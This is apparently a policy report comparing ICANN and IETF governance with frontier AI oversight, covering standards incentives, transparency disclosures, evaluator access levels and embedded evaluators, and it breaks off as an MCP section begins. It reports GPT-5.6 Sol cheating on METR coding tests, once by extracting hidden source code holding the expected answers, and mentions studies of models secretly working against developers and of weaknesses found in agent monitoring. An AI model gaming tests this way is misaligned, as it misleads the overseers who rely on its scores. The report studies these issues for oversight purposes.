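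Mueller counts ICANN's refusal to remove .ru from the root zone as evidence of its neutrality, but the refusal also served ICANN's interest. Removing .ru would soon have left most of the world unable to find Russian sites by name. Russian providers could have switched to a copy of the root zone that still included .ru, and other governments would have had good reason to prepare their own copies. ICANN's authority depends on nobody seeing a need for such copies.

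Others looked for ways to act without ICANN. Namecheap, GoDaddy and other registrars restricted their business with Russia. *ICANN bigwigs support sanctions on Russian domains* (Murphy, 2022) reported that 36 technology-policy veterans, including current and former ICANN directors, supported a separate list of sanctioned names and addresses that networks could choose to block. Such a list would leave the root zone unchanged.

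### Who can overrule ICANN?

Someone who dislikes an IETF standard can build another, but if ICANN refuses an applicant a new domain ending, the applicant has no comparable alternative, because a rival root would reach hardly anyone. The quality of ICANN's appeals therefore matters a great deal. Its main appeals procedure is the Independent Review Process (IRP), in which outside arbitrators decide whether ICANN has broken its bylaws or founding articles.

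In CircleID's *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory*, Sophia Bekele writes that her company applied to run .africa and won a ruling under the Independent Review Process (IRP) that ICANN's board had violated its bylaws. She says she then went to court, where a procedural rule blocked her because her lawyers had told the arbitrators that she had no other forum. She also cites Dot Registry, which won its case and an order for $235,000 in fees, though ICANN still denied its applications for .inc, .llc and .llp. Namecheap, another of her examples, won on its complaints about transparency, but the contracts it had objected to stayed as they were.

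Bekele is a party to one of these disputes, and her claim that winners got no meaningful remedy is slightly overstated, since an award of fees is worth something. But her examples do point to a weakness, which is that arbitrators can find that ICANN reached a decision improperly without giving the applicant what it applied for. She says a case can cost millions of dollars. Charles Mok, an Internet Society trustee whose article she was criticising, accepted her examples and replied that ICANN had at least included civil society from the beginning.

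ICANN's system for reviewing itself is also unsettled. In May 2026 the board paused its obligation to start certain periodic reviews while a community group works on reforming them. CADE's *ICANN Board approves funding changes and review reform measures* attributes the pause to overlapping reviews, heavy workloads and delays in carrying out earlier recommendations.

Bekele herself makes the strongest point in ICANN's favour. She says that ICANN was right to keep to its narrow technical task when commerce and media moved onto the internet, and not to start governing what people publish. That restraint limits the damage a bad decision can do. A company that fails to get its own domain ending can still buy a name under somebody else's, but if ICANN could remove publishers for their content, they would need a much better appeals process than the IRP.

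## Why do frontier models need no common protocol or registry?

Frontier models need no common protocol or registry because each one works without any agreement between its developer and other developers. A network must use TCP/IP to reach everyone else's machines, but an AI company can serve its customers without adopting a common standard. AI companies also don't need an entry in a shared list like the internet's root zone. The common rules that governments want for frontier AI would mostly limit harm to other people, so a company has much less reason to adopt them voluntarily than a network has to adopt TCP/IP.

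### Rail gauges and pollution limits

*International "Standards" and International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) distinguishes two problems that standards can address. In a coordination problem, everyone gains by making the same choice. Two railway companies whose lines meet both lose traffic if their rails are spaced differently. They may argue for years about which gauge to use, but once both have built to the same one, neither can profit by changing it alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the others do, but all would be better off if everyone cooperated. Two factories beside a lake may both want clean water, yet each saves money by continuing to dump its waste.

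Interconnection standards address coordination problems, so they largely enforce themselves. Externality standards address prisoner's dilemmas, so somebody usually has to reward firms that comply or penalise those that refuse. Abbott and Snidal also separate the effects of physical activity from the effects of public policy, which gives four categories. Roberts and Ziosi apply these categories to AI in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*

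| Category | Problem | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Technological interconnection | Products don't work together, like railway lines of different gauges | ISO/IEC 19941, on making cloud services work together |
| Transactional interconnection | Organisations have to negotiate every deal from scratch | Licences that set terms for sharing models and datasets |
| Physical externality | One party's activity directly harms another, as pollution does | ISO/IEC TR 5469, on the functional safety of AI systems |
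| Policy externality | One jurisdiction's rules affect companies elsewhere, as many EU rules do | Safety and ethics frameworks meant for use in several jurisdictions |

Roberts and Ziosi see comparatively little demand for technological interconnection standards in advanced AI, except among people who work with open models. They write that AI "is not like a rail gauge". Most of the standards effort has gone into the two externality categories.

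Email providers need a common protocol because they exchange messages, but frontier models don't have to exchange anything with one another. An email provider that refused to use the protocol could not deliver messages to anyone at another provider, and its customers would notice within minutes. If an AI developer refuses to run a common safety test, its model still works as before. A customer can also replace one company's model with another's without a common protocol, though rewriting some software and checking that the new model does the job can be inconvenient.

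The connections AI companies need already exist. Charles Mok, an Internet Society trustee, points out in CircleID's *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?* that most people experience AI as an application running on the internet. They type a domain name or open an app, and their device connects to the company's servers by IP address. The IETF and ICANN had solved the problem of coordinating these names and addresses long before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so AI companies never had to form their own body to do it.

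Connecting models to other software does create new coordination problems, and companies are developing common protocols for AI agents. According to Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable*, industry standards of this type usually cover how a technology works and seldom its effects on the people who depend on it. An agent can follow a common protocol and still help a criminal break into a bank.

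### Five developers and one safety measure

A hypothetical example shows why firms might all refuse a standard that would benefit them all. Suppose five developers can each adopt a safety measure at a cost of 3. Every adoption makes an accident less likely and gives each of the five, including the adopter, a benefit of 2, perhaps because an accident at one company would damage public trust in every developer.

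A developer that adopts the measure gives up 3 and gets back 2 from its own adoption, so it ends up 1 worse off than if it hadn't adopted, no matter how many others do. But if all five adopt, each receives 2 from every adopter, or 10 in total, and gives up 3, for a net gain of 7.

Now suppose the five developers are considering a shared data format instead. Adopting it also costs 3, but an adopter gains 2 for each *other* developer that uses the format, and a developer that refuses gains nothing. The table gives one developer's net result in both cases.

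| Other developers that adopt | Safety measure: adopt | Safety measure: refuse | Shared format: adopt | Shared format: refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 7 | 8 | 5 | 0 |

Adopting the shared format becomes worthwhile once two other developers have adopted it, and a developer that refused when the other four had adopted it would give up a gain of 5. A developer is always better off by 1 if it refuses the safety measure. Even if all five had promised to adopt the measure, any one of them could raise its own result from 7 to 8 by breaking the promise, lowering the result of each of the other four by 2.

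More generally, if the measure costs *c* and gives each of *N* developers a benefit *b*, the dilemma arises whenever

*b* < *c* < *N*·*b*.

Here 2 < 3 < 10, so the adopter's own benefit is less than the cost, but the group's benefit is greater. The calculation also counts only the developers. If the measure protects the public too, society loses even more when the companies refuse it. The closest precedent from the internet is therefore the slow spread of security standards such as HTTPS, which mainly protected website visitors.

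### What could change the sums

In the example, each developer would reverse its decision if it received an extra reward worth more than 1 for adopting, or a penalty worth more than 1 for refusing. Roberts and Ziosi say that externality standards typically need such pressure, whether regulatory, reputational or commercial. Their evidence comes from 50 interviews with AI standards experts only about fairness in language models, and they do not claim that it represents every area of AI. Interviews are among the few ways to find out who follows which standard, because there is no public record.

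Customers could pressure developers to adopt the measure. In some industries, a few very large buyers require a certificate from their suppliers, who comply to keep the business. If a certificate brought one of the five developers contracts worth 1.5, adopting the measure would leave it 0.5 better off even if no other developer adopted it. But Roberts and Ziosi expect this to work less well in AI, because companies in every sector buy the same general-purpose models and no single group of buyers has much power over the sellers. Their interviewees added that models change so often that a certificate might soon lose its value. Certifying the company's procedures instead might avoid that problem, but it would give buyers less information about the particular model.

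A developer might also fear being sued. If refusing the measure gave it a 1% chance of paying 150 in damages, its expected cost would be 1.5, again enough to change its mind. The fear would be weaker if victims struggled to prove that the measure would have prevented their loss. Governments can apply pressure more directly by referring to a standard in legislation, as the EU is doing with its AI Act. That may well get the standard adopted, but the standards body would then owe much of its authority to the law, unlike a technical steward.

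A disaster that threatened all the developers could change the calculation in two ways. First, it could make the measure more valuable to the company that adopts it. If each adoption were worth 3.5 to the adopter instead of 2, a company would benefit from adopting the measure even alone. Second, the measure might prevent the disaster only if all five companies adopted it. If preventing the disaster were worth 10 to each company, a developer would gain 7 by adopting the measure when the other four did too, but lose 3 if any of them refused, so its choice would depend on whether it trusted them to adopt. This would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem, in which the companies mainly need to convince one another that they are all complying.

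An agreement is also easier to sustain because there are few frontier developers and they face the same choice repeatedly. A company that drops the safety measure gains 1 this year, but if the other four then drop it too, the company loses 7 in every later year. This threat could hold an agreement together, but only if the others can detect when a company drops the measure, and secrecy about training makes that difficult. Carrying out the threat would also be odd, since four companies would be making their own models less safe to punish the fifth.

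*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a RAND study, describes how biologists voluntarily paused some of their own research. In the early 1970s, scientists learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some feared that a modified microbe might escape and cause cancer. Leading researchers stopped certain experiments, and laboratories in both universities and industry observed the pause. In 1975, about 140 people, including a Soviet delegation, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that the research should resume under restrictions.

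Vermeer attributes the success to a fairly small community with shared values and to a narrow set of technical questions. The biologists also had a personal stake, since they and their colleagues would probably have been among the first exposed to an escaped microbe. Restraint became harder as the questions became more ethical and commercial interests grew. In 2018 a Chinese scientist claimed to have created the first gene-edited babies, despite public warnings from other scientists and Chinese regulations.

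An open letter in 2023 called for a pause on training the most powerful AI models. Vermeer reports that even many of its authors and signatories promptly ignored it. A company lost nothing by continuing as long as its competitors did too, but it would have lost time by pausing alone. The letter's failure fits the five-developer example, though it doesn't prove that the incentives caused it. Some researchers disagreed about the danger, and a company that sees no benefit in a measure faces no dilemma about adopting it.

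Roberts and Ziosi's interviews give some further support to the incentive argument. Interviewees said that OpenAI and several other advanced AI companies were largely absent from the formal standards bodies. They suggested that these companies had no tradition of taking part and little reason to learn how, because their products did not depend on the standards. The same companies did take part in governance work at newer, faster organisations, so they were evidently willing to discuss common rules, but they had no technical need to do so through a particular body.

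### Looking for AI's root zone

ICANN can influence domain registries without passing laws because they need entries in the one list that almost everyone uses. An AI equivalent would have to be something every developer needs, which only one body can sensibly assign and which that body can withhold. In a February 2026 exchange under CircleID's *Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance*, Mark Datysgeld argued that nothing in AI meets this description. Developers can copy a set of open weights, retrain it and run it wherever they like without an entry in a shared list. He named computing power, model distribution platforms and regulators' demands as possible points of control, but thought none was likely to become unavoidable.

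Advanced chips are scarce and expensive, which gives their makers considerable power. A chipmaker can refuse an order or serve a larger customer first. Governments can also block sales to whole countries. Vermeer notes that the US Department of Commerce has restricted exports of the hardware used to train frontier models. A developer without access to such chips may fall behind even if its engineers are excellent.

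But a chip, unlike an IP address, works for whoever has it, with no entry in a shared list. An address is useful only because everybody else accepts that it belongs to a particular network. If two countries kept contradictory records of who owned a million chips, the chips would still run. Control over chips therefore rests on export law and the makers' commercial decisions. A central register might help a government enforce its rules, but the government would still have to do the enforcing.

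Chip controls also affect training more than copying. Vermeer found physical assets generally easier to govern than knowledge or software, citing encryption as a warning. For years the United States restricted exports of strong encryption products, which probably slowed their spread, but determined users still got them and American companies lost sales to foreign competitors. Open weights spread in the same way. Datysgeld points out that copies already sit on hard drives around the world and that open models can do a wide range of tasks on a consumer graphics card. Those models are generally less capable than the frontier ones, so chip controls may still slow a company that wants to train the next leading model, but they do little about models already in circulation.

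**Data centres** give their owners a similar power over developers who rent computing. A cloud company can refuse a customer or end a contract, and a government can order it to do so. The customer may then move to another provider or, with enough money, build its own data centre. No provider has to consult a global registry to operate.

This form of control will weaken if developers can train a powerful model on equipment spread over many sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) lists investments in companies working on such methods, including $43 million in Gensyn, $20 million each in Prime Intellect and Flower Labs, and $7.6 million in Pluralis Research. It also cites a goal of training models at the level of OpenAI's o3 by the end of 2025. Neither the funding nor the goal shows that the approach can match a large data centre, but investors are funding efforts to make the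 data centre easier to avoid. By contrast, even the operators of rival roots could not make the common root zone unnecessary.

A model registry is a more obvious imitation of ICANN. In *What Lessons Can We Learn from the Internet for AI/ML Evolution?*, published in Communications of the ACM, Mallik Tatipamula of Ericsson and Vint Cerf, the co-designer of TCP/IP, call for neutral registries to manage model identifiers, agent IDs and other shared resources. A precise model identifier could be useful if, for example, a laboratory tests a model in March and a hospital buys one with the same name in June. The hospital could use the identifier to check whether it was getting the version that the laboratory had tested.

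Unique identifiers for models don't require a central authority, though. A standard calculation called a cryptographic hash can turn a file of weights into a short code, and the chance that two different files produce the same code is negligible. Anyone with the file can repeat the calculation. For a closed model, only the company can calculate the code, so the hospital would have to trust the company or an inspector even with a registry.

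Several model registries could also coexist. A company might list a model under one name in a European registry and another in an American one, and the model would run normally in both places. If a registry refused or removed a model, the developer would lose customers only if they insisted on a listing, and would lose the right to sell only if a law required one. Buyers or the government, rather than the registry, would therefore have the power to exclude the developer.

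**Agent identities** are closer to the names and numbers that ICANN coordinates. Agents that deal with strangers across the internet need unique identifiers. If a traveller's AI agent asks an airline's agent to change a booking, the airline needs to know that the request comes from the traveller's agent and not an impostor's, and its reply has to reach the right agent. If two agents had the same identifier, one might receive the other's ticket or spend the other owner's money.

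The domain name system can already provide names for AI agents. A company can name each of its agents under its own domain, just as it names its websites and mail servers. Slides from an ITU (2026) workshop in Geneva argue for this approach because an organisation could advertise its agents without asking a new registry's permission, and could choose among domain endings, registrars and hosting companies. The slides present commercial agent registries as the likely alternative, and warn of obscure rules and of payments to promote less reputable agents. A registry owned by a large technology company might also leave out a competitor's agents, which would hurt the competitor if most customers looked for agents there.

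In *A critical and timely question*, Esther Dyson, ICANN's first chair, suggests a more ambitious use of the domain name system, in which a designated registry could set rules for AI agents that deal with the public. ICANN would not run the scheme directly. The registry could presumably cancel the name of an operator that broke the rules, as a domain registry can today, but the operator could buy a name under another ending and carry on. Cancellation would hurt much more if banks, shops and airlines refused agents from outside the designated registry, so the scheme's strength would depend on them.

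Even a successful agent registry would have little influence over how companies build frontier models. An identifier belongs to the agent and its operator, who may replace one company's model with another's without changing the name. A developer could lose every agent name it had registered and still train its next model. If the domain name system is good enough for naming agents, ICANN and the existing registries will do much of that work, with no need for a new steward.

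### How far does the comparison go?

Tatipamula and Cerf want an "IETF for AI" that would produce common ways for agents and models to communicate, together with neutral registries. They argue that TCP/IP gained worldwide trust because no company or government owned it, and they worry that a handful of large technology companies now control AI. Cerf himself works for Google, one of the frontier developers.

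Most of their proposals would solve coordination problems, and the IETF's history suggests that companies may adopt a good solution without being forced to. But common formats would not reduce a developer's control over its own training. Customers might switch between models more easily, but the same few companies would still decide how to build them. ICANN's history also complicates the argument that neutrality came first and trust followed. The US government supervised ICANN until 2016, and the rest of the world used the common root throughout because the drawbacks of leaving it were too great.

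Mok doubts that anyone can repeat ICANN's success. He credits it to fortunate timing, to a US government that wanted to hand over the work, and to the engineers who had built the early internet. He also thinks it was essential that domain names have to be unique and that registries can charge for them, which gives ICANN a steady income. AI has no comparable item to assign and charge for. People wanted a single internet, but most users and governments want a choice of AI systems, and many governments want their own.

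In his comments on the article, Mok says that ICANN cannot be a model for AI governance, but he does take from it the lesson that people outside governments and large companies should share in decisions. He sees very little of this in AI, where he thinks companies already have firm control and governments direct most of what is called governance. His proposal does not depend on a root zone, since a body can consult widely about any subject. But ICANN had some power to share with outsiders. Without such power, an AI body could hold equally open meetings, and developers might still ignore its decisions, even excellent ones.

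Mueller, the historian of ICANN, questions whether AI is a separate thing to govern. *Rethinking AI Governance* (Mueller, 2024) describes it as the latest product of a worldwide system of computing devices, networks, data and software. His April 2025 journal article, listed on Georgia Tech's *Milton L Mueller*, makes the same point in its title, *It's Just Distributed Computing*. In his view, seriously trying to govern AI would also mean controlling data, chips, cloud services and software, which would be either impossible or a dangerous concentration of power. He told Hendrix that a country may object to the Chinese company DeepSeek's model, but cannot stop it spreading when anybody can copy it.

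Mueller's argument works better for AI in general than for frontier models. Thousands of organisations use AI in ways that are hard to separate from ordinary software, but only a few companies train the most capable models. A body could ask those companies to run the same safety test without supervising everyone who writes a program. Datysgeld, who objects to calling the whole field corporate, accepts that control over frontier training, deployment and evaluation is a narrower question.

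Mueller does think ICANN has lessons for people concerned about AI. According to Georgia Tech, his book ends by recommending that they consider industry self-regulation, cross-border arrangements and bodies open to many groups before national controls. He sees ICANN as evidence that people can invent a workable institution outside the state. That is fair, but ICANN's inventors had one list to coordinate, and by his own account AI has no such centre.

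Vermeer compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He concludes that the internet's form of governance would suit AI only if AI posed minimal risks. When engineers designed the internet, nobody saw it as an obvious threat to human safety or national security, so governments could leave most technical decisions to private groups. Vermeer thinks nuclear governance may offer more useful lessons if AI is dangerous, expensive to develop and dependent on physical equipment that governments can monitor. He asks people who favour openness in AI to explain how it would deal with serious risks and international competition.

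Risk alone does not determine whether companies will follow a voluntary standard. Website owners were slow to adopt HTTPS even though unencrypted sites did not threaten civilisation. Makers of a very dangerous technology could still widely adopt common protocols if they needed to connect their products. Risk has more effect on how long people can wait for a standard to be adopted. Internet users could wait many years for encryption, but a government that feared a catastrophic AI accident would be unlikely to give developers that long to adopt a safety measure.

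## What do secret weights and training methods keep from an outside body?

Secret weights and training methods prevent an outside body from independently checking most claims about a frontier model. The body can test the model's behaviour, usually on the developer's terms, but the results depend heavily on how it runs the test. By contrast, an engineer who doubts an IETF specification can implement it and see whether the implementation works with other people's products.

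### What a full check would need

Suppose a developer announces that its new model is no help in planning a cyberattack because the developer removed hacking guides from the training data. To check this as thoroughly as an engineer checks a specification, an outsider would need the training data, to search for guides the filter missed, and the training code, to see how the filter worked and what the later stages of training rewarded. With the weights, she could examine the model directly and test whether a little extra training brings out a hidden ability. With enough computing power, she could retrain the model without the filter and compare the two versions. She would also want the logs of what people asked the model and what it did, to check whether anyone got such help after release.

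*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 points of disclosure. This latest edition of the index covers the companies' flagship models as of May 2025.

| What an outsider would need | What it would help her check | What the 13 companies disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | How the model works inside, and what it does once altered | Five released them |
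| Training data | What the model could have learned | Eight gave no access to the data and did not disclose its size, languages or subjects |
| Training code | Whether the developer's account of the training is true | Only IBM released code for training and running its model |
| Computing power | Whether the same recipe gives the same result | Only IBM and Writer said how much the final training run used |
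| Logs | What happens when people use the model | None published even detailed figures on the amount of use |

The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. Changes to the index may explain part of the fall, since Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the 100 indicators and made others stricter. But some companies did stop disclosing information. AI21 Labs, for example, had disclosed its training compute in 2024 but no longer did.

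Companies disclosed least about what goes into a model. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each scored at most 3 of the 34 points in this area, while IBM scored all 34. IBM put the total cost of its model at about $10 million, and the developers thought to use the most computing power were also the most secretive about how much they used. IBM has shown that a company can publish such details and stay in business, but a frontier developer might still lose something by doing the same.

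Even a true disclosure may be too general to check. According to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, Anthropic gets training data from web crawling, its own products, licences, human annotators and other models. Our outsider would learn that hacking guides could have entered the data by several routes, but not whether the data contained any.

Even if a developer published everything and an outside researcher could afford to repeat the training, her weights would differ from the developer's, because training would start from different random numbers and small differences build up. A successful repeat would show that the method produces a similar model, which is good evidence, but weaker than two machines exchanging data correctly.

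*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) explains that what people can obtain after an accident depends on their relationship to the developer. The developer has the weights, the data and the training records. A business that built a product on the model has its own logs, the instructions it gave the model and a record of the tools its agents used. A regulator typically has only the model's inputs and outputs, and needs the developer's cooperation to get anything more. Access before release is also often voluntary. According to Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026), Anthropic declined to let the UK's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release.

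### From the public interface to the weights

Anyone with an account can question a released model, but a refusal is hard to interpret. The model may lack the information, it may have been trained to refuse, or a separate filter may have blocked the reply. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts the deeper kinds of access into three levels by how much of the model's internals an evaluator can reach.

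**Black-box access** lets an evaluator send inputs to a model and read its outputs. Before release, the developer may also supply a version not trained to refuse requests, switch off the filters, or show the reasoning the model writes before its answer. Such testing can establish that a dangerous ability exists, since one clear success is enough, but it is much less reliable for establishing that an ability is absent.

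Say a model gives a harmful answer to a certain question with probability *p* on each try. The chance of seeing that answer at least once in *n* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If *p* is 1 in 100,000, an evaluator who asks a question 10,000 times has a 9.5% chance of seeing it. She would need about 300,000 tries per question for a 95% chance.

**Grey-box access** adds limited information about the model's internal calculations. With the probability of each fragment of text, the evaluator can work out how likely a particular answer is without waiting for it to appear. If the fragments have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, then

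log *P*(answer) = log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + …

She could find the 1-in-100,000 answer in one calculation if she had thought of its wording in advance. Charnock and colleagues also put custom fine-tuning (further training on the evaluator's own examples) at this level. If a few examples bring out a harmful ability, a determined user might be able to bring it out too, so fine-tuning gives a better estimate of the worst case.

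**White-box access** lets the evaluator see and change all the model's internal calculations. For instance, she can look for patterns associated with lying, or alter the calculations to see whether the model then does something that questioning never revealed. Charnock and colleagues expect this level of access to give the most accurate results.

Even with the weights, an evaluator cannot tell what a company knew or whether it followed its own rules. That requires access to training data, source code, logs and internal documents, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls "outside-the-box" access. The paper describes both this access and access to model internals as highly limited in practice.

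The labels for levels of access are not settled. *AI Forensics* uses "grey-box" for the logs and settings that a business customer holds, without any of the model's internals. A company that promised an evaluator grey-box access could therefore mean either of two quite different things. A technical steward could settle such terms without seeing any secrets.

Short access periods also limit what outside evaluators can do. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. But Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research, a non-profit evaluator, and the UK institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluators with three weeks or less usually have no time to design new tests or repeat those that failed.

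### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. Both companies have since signed agreements, and Anthropic's agreement with METR comes closer to Amodei's promise than anything OpenAI has arranged.

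METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that tests frontier models. Six of its employees now have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture (how its calculations are arranged). Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may dispute these in public without revealing what it had to remove.

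UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks. The comparison fits the type of access, because examiners and METR can both look at how a company behaves, not just at its finished product. But unlike a bank, which cannot choose its regulator, Anthropic chose METR.

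Anthropic gives other evaluators less. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish. Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, will test models and be funded directly by Anthropic. Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, and Accenture does not seem to meet that standard.

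OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the main terms:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, examining whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.
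- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour, but cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

Apollo's work shows what deeper access can add. One claim Apollo will assess is that training gave models no incentive to undermine their developers. Questioning the finished model could hardly settle this, so Apollo will see training data, earlier versions of models and records of changes to training. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

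Thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues they fall well short of Altman's pledge. The evaluators have no access to Slack, where staff discuss their work, and can talk only to certain people. None of the four has the job of checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. This criticism seems right, since an employee would not normally need a new agreement for each question.

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Either way, other employees may now be more cautious with evaluators, who depend on them to learn where to look.

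Closer access has already produced some findings. According to METR, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee found new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents during a three-week exercise, published on 22 October. METR has also published two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report since mid-October. For an earlier review, described in METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, it saw five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tries to mark the conclusions that rest on such material, but readers can't examine the material themselves the way they could examine an IETF working group's public archive.

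### Why a test score is weaker than a working connection

When two programs follow the same protocol, engineers on both sides can see whether they exchange data. A failure usually has a definite cause, such as a number in the wrong place. A model's test score, however, depends on the choice of tasks, the wording of the instructions, the software that connects the model to its tools, and the rules for what counts as success. A low score may mean that the model is weak, or that the evaluator's setup kept it from performing as well as it can.

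METR's test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 is an extreme example. METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, in one task by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer.

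Imagine ten tasks of the same length, of which a model solves three without cheating, cheats on five and fails two. If the evaluator counts cheating as failure, the success rate is 30%. If she counts it as success, the rate is 80%. If she excludes the five tasks the model cheated on, the rate is 60%, but it rests on only five tasks. Tasks of this length fall within the model's time horizon under the second and third methods but not the first.

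METR (2026) obtained these values for the real model:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's standard method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

The highest value is more than 20 times the lowest, although all three come from the same model and the same tasks. METR considers none of them a robust measurement, so it had to rely partly on the long-term trend and partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

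METR did this work under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result and understood the review to be about confidentiality. But METR notes that OpenAI had a legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information, and it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

A score can also mislead when the training data included the test questions and the model learned the answers. Only someone who can search the training data can measure this overlap, and Wan and colleagues found that none of the 13 companies disclosed how much there was. Twelve published results on what their models could do, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts others would need to repeat the tests.

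A technical steward could make scores easier to compare by standardizing the tasks, the instructions and how cheating is handled. It would then have to decide whether to publish the tasks. If it did, they would probably end up in training data, and scores would rise without the models becoming more capable. If it kept them secret, outsiders couldn't check whether the tasks were any good. The IETF doesn't face this choice, because a product built specifically to pass a TCP test will also work with TCP.

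### Could a steward publish everything?

A steward of frontier AI could not simply demand that companies publish their weights and methods, because people could use some of that material to cause harm. TLS, which encrypts web traffic, avoids this problem by keeping its method separate from its secrets. Anyone can check the method for flaws, while each website keeps its own key private. A model's weights can't be divided this way, because the numbers an evaluator wants to inspect are the same ones a criminal would want to run.

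A company can filter requests on its own servers, ban a customer or withdraw a model. None of this works on a downloaded copy, whose owner can run it without the filters and train away its refusals. Releasing the weights is also permanent. If the IETF publishes a faulty protocol, it can issue a correction for users to adopt, but someone who wants the dangerous version of a model has no reason to delete it. Publishing training methods creates a similar risk more slowly, since a capable group could use them to build a comparable model.

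Charnock and colleagues warn that test reports can be hazardous because full transcripts may contain details about specific pathogens or ways round safeguards. Evaluators with grey-box access may work out a model's size and parts of its design, and those who work for several companies may carry know-how from one to another. Attackers also target evaluators. METR reported in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

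Critics of secrecy reply that it mainly protects the companies already in the lead. Competitors have to rediscover methods the leaders have paid for, and customers have to take the leaders' claims on trust. The index gives this argument considerable support. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data, that companies may see their computing resources as a competitive advantage, and that reporting risks could expose them to more lawsuits. None of these motives is about preventing an attack. Ten of the 13 companies also disclosed none of the key information on environmental impact, such as water consumption, though it is hard to see how a criminal could misuse it.

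The critics are right about information of that kind, and probably about the overlap between training data and tests. Their case is much weaker for the weights of the most capable models, because a mistaken release can't be undone and could harm people who had no say in it. Training data and methods are harder to judge, because details that help an evaluator would also help a competitor and perhaps an attacker.

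But information that should be kept from the public may still be safe to share with some inspectors. Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage the risks of deeper access with methods already used in other industries, such as temporary accounts, records of who opened which file, and supervised reading rooms. An evaluator can also study a model's internals through a special interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Some more advanced tools for protecting secrets still need to become more efficient before developers can rely on them for very large models.

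At Anthropic, even METR staff with company laptops don't have access to details of model architecture. There is a security argument for this restriction, since a leak could help someone build a similar model, but a leak would also help Anthropic's competitors. An outsider can't tell which concern weighed more.

A steward that relied on confidential inspection would have to vet its staff, protect what they learned and publish its conclusions while withholding some of the evidence. It could still discuss test methods and definitions openly, but it could not open its inspections to everyone, as the IETF does with its working groups.

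## Which internet-style bodies has AI already produced?

AI has produced shared protocols, and bodies to maintain them, where AI systems have to connect to other software. The most widely used is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which links AI applications to tools and is now hosted by a foundation that AI companies set up. The IETF and several other bodies are working on how AI agents identify themselves and how AI companies may use web pages. This work leaves the training and release of models to the companies that build them.

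### One tool call

Suppose a woman asks an AI assistant when she is free on Thursday. Without tools, the model can only list the steps for finding out, and she has to carry them out herself (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). To give the assistant access to her calendar, a programmer has to write a connector between them.

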